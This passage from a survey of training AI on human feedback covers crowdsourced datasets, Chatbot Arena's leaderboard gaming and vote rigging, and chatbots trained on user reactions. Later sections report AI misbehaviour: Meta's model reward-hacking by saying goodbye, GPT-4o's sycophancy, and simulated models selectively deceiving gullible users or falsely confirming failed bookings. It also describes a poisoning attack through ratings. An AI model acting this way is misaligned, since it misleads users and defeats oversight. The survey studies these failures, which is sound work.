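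OpenAssistant lasted less than a year. In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, a post on his software blog, Willison reports that Kilcher announced the closure in October 2023. The organisers called the project a success because other teams had used the data in their own training, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. Many volunteers had reportedly lost interest by then. LAION, the open research group that hosted the project, published a final version of the dataset.

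### Pick-a-Pic

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app whose volunteers rated images they were making for themselves. The app generated two images from a user's written prompt. The user chose the better one or declared a tie, and the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. This continued until the user changed the prompt. Users made these choices to get a picture they liked, so the researchers collected preference pairs without asking for extra work.

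The team found its users through social media and collected 968,965 choices from 6,394 people, an average of about 152 each. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. It also capped each person at 1,000 interactions, which limited how far a few enthusiasts could dominate the data, though it raised the cap from time to time.

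Kirstain and colleagues then had other people judge 500 of the same pairs, each from a different user. They call these people experts, but the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues. A judge got one point for matching the user's choice and half a point if only one of the two had called a tie. The judges scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for random guessing. PickScore, a reward model the team trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5.

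The researchers describe PickScore's result as superhuman, but they also point out that the humans it beat were judging someone else's picture without knowing what that person had in mind. Those judges' disagreement with the users supports asking whoever wrote the prompt. The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers don't report how often users would have repeated their own choices. If people choose differently from one day to the next, some of the disagreement is noise that no judge could have predicted.

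The team also tested two reward models from other groups. ImageReward, trained on 136,892 comparisons by crowdworkers who followed set criteria, scored 61.1 per cent. HPS, trained on about 25,000 choices by users on the Discord server of Stability AI, an image-generation company, scored 66.7 per cent. The model trained on unpaid users' choices did better here despite having less data, but the test also consisted of choices by unpaid users, and the models differed in design as well as in data.

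Other people shared the users' taste to some extent. PickScore chose the best of 100 images for each of 100 prompts, and the friends and colleagues preferred its choice to an ordinary image from the same generator 71 per cent of the time.

Researchers still use the Pick-a-Pic data. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators that need only a few processing steps, describes a second version with 851,293 pairs. The dataset also includes an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can study individual tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate set of preferences to each of the 631 people with the most comparisons and tests the results on 50 withheld choices per person.

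### Chatbot Arena

In April 2023 a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, notes that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation. The platform also chooses which two models appear, so fans can't choose their favourite.

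*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site gave visitors free use of more than 50 models, including GPT-4 and Claude, to encourage them to take part. Visitors must accept terms that let the site publish their data. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 243,329 votes. The site ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here gives each model a single strength instead of scoring each response.

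To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, as well as others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They looked up facts online and took three to five minutes over each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

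Voters and students could agree often without noticing the same things, because GPT-4 Turbo usually won. Voters chose it over Llama 2 81.2 per cent of the time, and one student did so 89.4 per cent of the time. If each had chosen at those rates regardless of the particular answers, they would still have agreed in about 75 per cent of cases (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The last column of the table gives this figure for each comparison. It is approximate because it ignores ties.

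| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Student | Agreement with voters | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | First | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Second | 77.8% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second | 83.1% | 71% |

The voters did little better than chance in the comparison with Llama 2, and moderately better in the one with GPT-3.5. The students agreed with each other 89.8 per cent of the time for Llama 2 and 79.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues mostly attribute the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

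This matters more for training than for ranking. A ranking needs only the overall result, and everyone agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the three models. A reward model learns from every label, so if voters regularly miss errors in attractive answers, it will learn to miss them too. Wang and colleagues found that length and formatting explained much of WorldPM's disagreement with Arena visitors, which suggests that voters do this.

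Surge AI is much more critical of Arena votes. Its staff reviewed 500 of them and disagreed with 52 per cent, in part because voters had preferred confident, well-formatted answers that were wrong. Surge sells paid labelling, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its sample may also have included closer contests than those the students judged.

Developers can exploit voters' preferences. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that it had customised for human preference. According to Surge, this version answered a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the standard version to Arena and promised to tighten their rules.

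### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and identified 27 private models that Meta had tested on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, and the team found none from academic laboratories. A company could test several variants under anonymous names and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they also had a stake in the rankings.

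Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if the models are identical, because luck affects each score. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

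The team's simulation of larger numbers of variants is less convincing. The team reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of the simulation, objects that the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose spread they had chosen. It reports negligible differences after simulating 50 identical models. The spread does determine the size of the gain for a given number of variants. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of about 27 points.

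When identical models get different scores, the difference comes entirely from the limited number of votes, and it shrinks as more votes arrive. This is the operators' main defence, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that fresh votes quickly remove the selection bias. The operators also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release.

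New votes can correct a lucky score, but a company that tests 27 variants still has a better chance of finding one that voters really do prefer than a company that tests only one. Willison complained that the operators' first reply did not address this advantage, which rewards companies for designing models around the leaderboard. LMArena later said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, within the limits of its system. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the operators were also considering a fairer way to choose which models appear.

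### Access to votes and prompts

Developers also gain data from each private variant they test. A developer that serves its model through its own connection to Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public releases or request a 20 per cent share of the data on its own models, including the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka.

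Anyone can train on the votes that Arena publishes, including a set of about 100,000, but LMArena (2025) says that it releases only a fraction of its data. Each vote is a ready-made preference pair, and if a developer's own model took part, one of the two responses may be on-policy for that model.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors.

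| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers take this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena. They trained the models by imitation, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of Arena's prompts and answers than for the value of its votes. One would also expect training on conversations to have a narrow benefit, since MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

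Recent prompts are especially useful because visitors repeat one another. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word the next month.

### Fake votes

A leaderboard that anyone can vote on can be rigged. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests against equally strong opponents, and someone adds 100 fake wins. It now has 1,600 wins and 1,500 losses. On a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the fake wins raise its rating by 400 × log₁₀(1,600/1,500), or about 11 points. The two copies of Cohere's model were only 17 points apart, with four other models between them, so 11 points could move a model up the table.

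Arena pairs models at random, so someone trying to rig a model's ranking would first have to wait for it to appear. Seeing it 100 times would take about 300 contests if it appeared in 34 per cent of them, and about 3,000 if it appeared in 3.3 per cent. Random pairing therefore best protects the models that appear least often.

Someone trying to rig the ratings would also have to recognise the model without seeing its name. Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer, which stops people from doing this by asking the model what it is. The filter is a weaker defence against a dishonest developer, which could match an answer on the screen to one its own servers had just sent.

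Chiang and colleagues also tested a way to detect suspicious voters. For each vote, they calculated how often earlier visitors comparing the same two models had voted the same way. If only 9 of 99 earlier voters had preferred the second model, a new vote for it would get a value of (1 + 9)/100, or 0.10. They flagged a voter as anomalous if the same IP address produced a run of low values. They checked at five random moments within the first 100 votes so that nobody could plan around the test.

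Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 25 users whose behaviour was plainly odd, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the odd users and wrongly flagged one normal user. They describe this as a true positive rate of about 90 per cent, but that figure is the share of flagged users who really were odd. Most of the 12 odd users the method missed had behaved oddly only some of the time.

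A competent vote-rigger would behave that way, voting honestly until the model they wanted to promote appeared. Spreading the votes over many internet addresses would make detection even harder. None of the 25 unusual users was known to be promoting a model, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate fraud. Pick-a-Pic's compulsory logins and limits on speed would make rigging harder, although Kirstain and colleagues did not measure their effect. On Arena, where the average visitor had cast fewer than three votes by early 2024, a compulsory login might also drive away many honest voters.

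### Arena as a company

Arena is now a private company backed by venture capital. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January 2026, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a later round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

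The public can still rank models for free, but since September 2025 LMArena has sold detailed evaluations, compiled from community feedback, to AI laboratories and other businesses. Annualised revenue from these sales passed $30 million in December 2025 and, the company says, reached $100 million the following June. LMArena says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use its evaluations to improve their models. Votes can therefore influence how companies develop models even if no one uses them directly as training labels.

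Arena therefore earns money from businesses whose products it ranks, which makes independent checks more important. Outsiders can run these checks only on the data that Arena chooses to release. The payments don't show that Arena favours its customers, and Singh and colleagues' evidence of unequal treatment predates the paid service.

### Why people take part

The three projects drew very different amounts of work from each person.

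| Project | What volunteers got in return | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | A part in building an open alternative to ChatGPT, with points and leaderboards | About 46 tasks |
| Pick-a-Pic | Pictures they wanted | About 152 choices |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | Free use of leading models | About 2.7 votes |

OpenAssistant required the most effort from volunteers and relied most on their enthusiasm for a cause. Well-known members of the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community promoted the project, and Spanish became the second most common language in its data. Many newcomers also joined when videos about the project appeared on YouTube. But such enthusiasm can fade, particularly once a project has released a dataset and a working model.

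Pick-a-Pic and Arena depend less on goodwill because people get something each time they visit. Arena also regularly offers something new, and Chiang and colleagues saw the number of votes jump whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. By January 2026 LMArena claimed more than 5 million monthly users, but it didn't say how many of them voted.

What a project offers also affects who takes part and what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. Singh and colleagues note that in a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. A developer training a model for lawyers or nurses would find few questions from either group there.

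Arena can offer free access only while someone pays to run the models. Singh and colleagues note that many developers let the site use their models for free, so Arena relies on the companies it ranks both for the free access that attracts voters and for part of its income.

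## Deployed systems that learn from their users' reactions

Visitors to Arena know they are voting. Most people who open a chatbot have come for something else, and any judgement they leave, such as a heart on a message or a thumbs-down, is a by-product. Training on these reactions creates a loop, because it changes what users see and react to next. Researchers tried such loops in two online social spaces before ChatGPT existed.

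### Cobot in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Users move between rooms, talk, and act by typing verbs such as "comfort". They formed a community, and many had known one another for years. In September 1999 researchers, several of them from AT&T Labs, connected a program called Cobot, which ran in a busy public room and answered questions about who talked to whom. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that Cobot became one of the things users interacted with most.

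In May 2000 the team began a five-month experiment in which Cobot acted unprompted and learned from users' responses. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe it in *Cobot*. Every few minutes the program picked one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, staying silent or starting a "roll call" (a local game in which people sign up to a phrase). Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and the program attributed the feedback to its latest action. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls Cobot the first software agent to learn from both rewards and punishments.

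The program also counted verbs such as "hug" and "spank", at a lower weight. Many users had been typing these at Cobot long before it could learn from them, according to *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000). The signal was therefore natural, but it was noisy because a hug might be thanks for an answer and have nothing to do with the action Cobot had just chosen.

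Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, so only about one action in twenty drew feedback. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", did so 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. The team had expected a few people to dominate, so it had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for M chose them 99 per cent of the time, but Cobot went back to a more even mixture when M left. Under a single shared policy, M's preferences might have shaped what Cobot did for everyone else too. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random, since they had given too little feedback to reveal a preference.

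Average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations other than a failure to learn: people tired of actions they had enjoyed when they were new, and people whose tastes Cobot had learned saw less need to reward it. User M and another keen trainer gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had adapted strongly to each of them. A developer who sees reactions become less frequent therefore can't tell contented users from bored ones without some other measure.

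### An agent that asked strangers about their photos

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, used people's replies, or their silence, as the reward. Their agent posted questions under pictures on Instagram in order to improve a computer vision model. The people who had uploaded the pictures had no reason to answer a dull or baffling question, so the agent had to find questions that they would answer and that the vision model could not. Its reward combined the two aims:

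reward = α × (predicted chance of an informative reply) + (1 − α) × (vision model's uncertainty about the answer)

In a made-up example with α at 0.5, a question about the colour of a shirt might have a 0.6 chance of a reply and an uncertainty of 0.1, for a reward of 0.35. Asking whether a tool suits left-handed people might have a 0.1 chance of a reply and an uncertainty of 0.7, for a reward of 0.40. A question about the kind of flowers in a vase, with a 0.4 chance of a reply and an uncertainty of 0.5, would have the highest reward, 0.45. The agent learned to predict replies from its own record, using questions that received an informative reply as positive examples and the rest as negative examples.

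The agent asked 236,000 questions over eight months, and the share that drew an informative reply rose from 22 to 33 per cent. Of the questions that hired people had reworded, 37 per cent drew one, so the agent ended up not far below human skill. The vision model's accuracy on questions about social media images rose from 18.1 to 39.4 per cent. The same number of labels from existing datasets raised it only from 11.2 to 17.5 per cent, although those labels didn't come from social media, which put them at a disadvantage in this test.

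The team also tested each half of the reward separately. The version rewarded only for uncertainty asked long, difficult questions, and its reply rate fell to 12.3 per cent. The version rewarded only for replies got the most replies, but it kept asking the same few easy questions about colours and the time of day, so the replies taught the vision model very little.

People's answers were free, but the project still paid crowdworkers to check every question for offensiveness before the agent posted it, and paid others to supply the test set. The team shut down another version when it began posting incoherent questions and its reply rate fell to 6 per cent.

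### Hearts as a training signal

Meta has tested the idea on its mass-market chatbot, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a version of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on users' "Love" reactions. Users leave one by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart, and only about one message in a thousand gets one.

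The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to lasting satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, it compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, which would turn a 25 per cent chance into about 26.5 per cent. Thumbs-up reactions had a slightly weaker link, and thumbs-down reactions were associated with lower odds. The comparison adjusts for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but friendly people may both give more hearts and come back more often, so it doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same users would keep them.

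Han and colleagues then built a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the conversation so far and the latest response. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, though most of these probably came from users who were satisfied but didn't react, or didn't know they could.

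The team tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from single reactions instead of preference pairs. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether raters had preferred it. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons, and the gap narrowed with more data. The lack of paired comparisons in user reactions is therefore a fairly minor problem.

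The finished reward model was good at predicting hearts. Given a random message with a heart and a random one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. It also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced among real users. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Hearts tended to go to encouraging messages and friendly goodbyes, as well as to factual answers that users believed were correct. The team concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

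The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

The other two reward models were trained on paid labour, one on annotators' comparisons for helpfulness and the other on expert annotators' labels for safety. During training, the policy generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The team fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and trained three policies that differed only in the weight on hearts. It then randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts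 for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version got 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, and the moderate version got 9.7 per cent more. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although many came from the same people. The increase was greatest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

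Helpfulness and safety both fell in Han and colleagues' own figures, although they summarise the result as more hearts "while maintaining" both. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only differences between the scores are meaningful. If the scores are on the model's original scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52 per cent.

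### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

The rise in goodbyes is a case of reward hacking, where a policy raises its score through a feature that is correlated with good responses but doesn't make them better. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

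The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them well, and did so again after every further message. The moderate version said "bye" more often than the baseline but didn't get stuck like this. The team hadn't thought to check for goodbyes, though it had guarded against longer answers, another common form of reward hacking, by checking that the reward model's scores depended little on length. This kept the change in average length to no more than 2 per cent.

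Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one. For future work, they suggest rewarding the policy for hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, since a helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. Both remedies rely on hired annotators' judgements to limit the influence of users' reactions.

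### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a larger failure of this kind in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

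OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

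The thumbs data may not be the only cause. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals or a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't estimate how much it contributed. The explanation is still plausible, because adding a reward for users' approval at Meta also left the policy less well optimised for everything else. The researchers there could show this by changing a single weight.

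OpenAI's account also describes how the update passed its checks. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, training on their reactions will make a model more flattering, and the model will then do well in a trial that measures those same reactions. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

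OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term measures are harder to train on because, as Han and colleagues warn, signals such as whether a user returns are difficult to predict from any particular response.

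### Flattery aimed at a few

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI acted within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn to mislead only the users who would reward it for doing so. They used simulated users because experimenting on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. In most of their tests, another language model played the user and rated the replies.

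The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already had safety training. They collected its conversations, labelled the best-rated ones good and the worst-rated ones bad, trained the model on those labels and repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from single responses marked good or bad.

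When all the simulated users were exploitable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in people who wanted approval for it. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when its tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly. A chatbot discussing politics learned to agree with any view, however extreme.

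The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users exploitable. In a group of 1,000 users, that would mean 20 who approve of a reply that encourages a harmful habit and 980 who prefer sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 980 of them, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 1,000. Training on ratings therefore favours telling them apart, provided that the conversation contains some clue. In the experiment the clue was a description of the user's background, which suggested that the exploitable users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist and that the others were independent. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the first group and behaved properly with the second. Williams and colleagues report that it still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

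Standard tests did not detect this. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised could have the same weakness if they measure how a model treats an average user.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. After this filtering, though, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about bookings and began to deceive users more subtly, talking them out of travelling by, for instance, mentioning bad weather at the destination.

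The simulations show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it would happen with real people. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that exploitation would be rewarded. In one scenario, which they describe as unrealistic, users enjoy the results of a harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users can be exploited. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved in much the same way, but all of them date from 2024.

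Williams and colleagues see a difference between users and paid labellers. A model can learn to mislead labellers too, but it usually knows nothing about the labeller who will judge a given answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share. A user's own messages give it a good deal of information about the person who will rate its answer.

### Trolls and saboteurs

Some real users try to do harm, unlike the simulated ones. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of launching it in March 2016, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay would repeat phrases on request, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour it had learned. Most developers concluded from Tay that they couldn't let a public system learn from everyone without some kind of filter.

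Filters usually look for bad examples or for bad users. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using them to train a classifier to recognise offensive messages. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled correctly, assigned about ten to each imaginary user, and made half of the users trolls who gave wrong labels in various ways.

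To find suspicious labels, the team split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part it hadn't seen. One filter removed each label that differed from the prediction. Another first removed all labels from users whose labels differed too often, then removed the remaining suspicious labels. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, which was 4 per cent when there were no trolls.

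| What the trolls did | No filter | Single labels removed | Users, then labels removed | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same with messages that were hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Called every message safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only subtly offensive messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

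Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to repeat themselves. A user who gives one odd label may have made a mistake, but one who gives eight out of ten is probably doing it on purpose. The method failed against the trolls in the last row, who supplied so many offensive messages marked as safe that the models used for checking probably learned to label such messages the same way, and the filters then removed honest labels instead.

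Crowdworkers rated 31 per cent of a sample of real users' messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, as poor quality, and about two-fifths of those as rude or inappropriate. Ju and colleagues found that judging users by their whole record also improved detection on this data.

This approach suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a message is abusive. On matters of taste, the filter would remove both trolls and users who often disagree with the majority because they want something different. The Qwen team had the same difficulty when it tried to clean forum votes with an existing reward model, because the cleaning mostly passed on that model's preferences.

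A saboteur can have a more specific aim than a troll. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one person with an ordinary account could in principle change what a model tells everyone else, using only prompts and ratings. In the paper's tests, a few hundred malicious interactions were enough to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model more likely to write insecure code. The changes carried over to questions quite unlike the attacker's and had no noticeable effect on standard benchmark scores, so a developer checking only general ability would have missed them.

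Hillel and colleagues give good evidence against many developers' assumption that training on ratings mainly affects tone. Their evidence is weaker against those developers' other assumption, that one user's ratings would have a negligible effect among millions. They simulated the feedback and worked mainly with a model of 7 billion parameters, and in a main set of experiments malicious examples made up a tenth of the training data. A single person could hardly supply a tenth of the ratings in a product with millions of users. The researchers cite other work suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, in which case a larger product would be no safer, but they didn't test this on a live system.

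A cap on each account's contribution, like the one in Pick-a-Pic, would make such an attack harder, provided that opening another account is difficult.

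## Combining the votes of people who disagree, in theory and in Community Notes

Filters can remove trolls, but honest raters also disagree, as younger and older people did in the HUMAINE study. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's votes has to combine conflicting votes into a single score for each response. Standard training does this with a built-in voting rule, which the developer may never notice. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X where volunteers rate notes on other people's posts, uses a rule designed for raters who disagree.

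### What a single score does with different tastes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on "hidden context", meaning information missing from the model's input. This includes who the rater is and, if a developer has mixed helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, which standard the rater applied.

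A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For pairwise comparisons, a response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

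| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A wins under majority rule because most raters prefer it to each of the others. B has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. A reward model fitted to these choices would score B about 0.3 above A, and so predict that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. More data wouldn't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the table.

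B may be a reasonable compromise, but it wins only because C is an option. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. C is in effect a worse copy of B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that such near-duplicates badly affect Borda count. A chatbot's responses to the same prompt are often very similar, so the winner could depend on which ones the developer happened to sample.

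The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people compare every pair of responses equally often. Forum archives meet neither condition. Both responses in a pair come from the same thread, and the timestamp rule discards more than half of the pairs. A reward model trained on an archive may therefore rank responses differently from Borda count, but it still represents everyone's choices with a single score per response.

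Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each of the 80 per cent who are well off and gives 50 to each of the others. Mentioning it would bring an average gain of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per student, yet 80 per cent of the comparisons would go against it. No training method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone felt. But giving more weight to strong feelings would favour people with extreme views.

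Disagreement does less harm when it behaves like random noise that affects every response in the same way. Under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks responses by their average value to raters. Stray votes on a forum might be close to this kind of noise, but differences between rich and poor students are not.

Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If 21 of the 60 people who prefer A claimed to like C more than B, B's count would fall to 0.595 and A would win. Volunteers who know that a developer will train on their ratings could plan this, unlike people who voted on a forum years ago.

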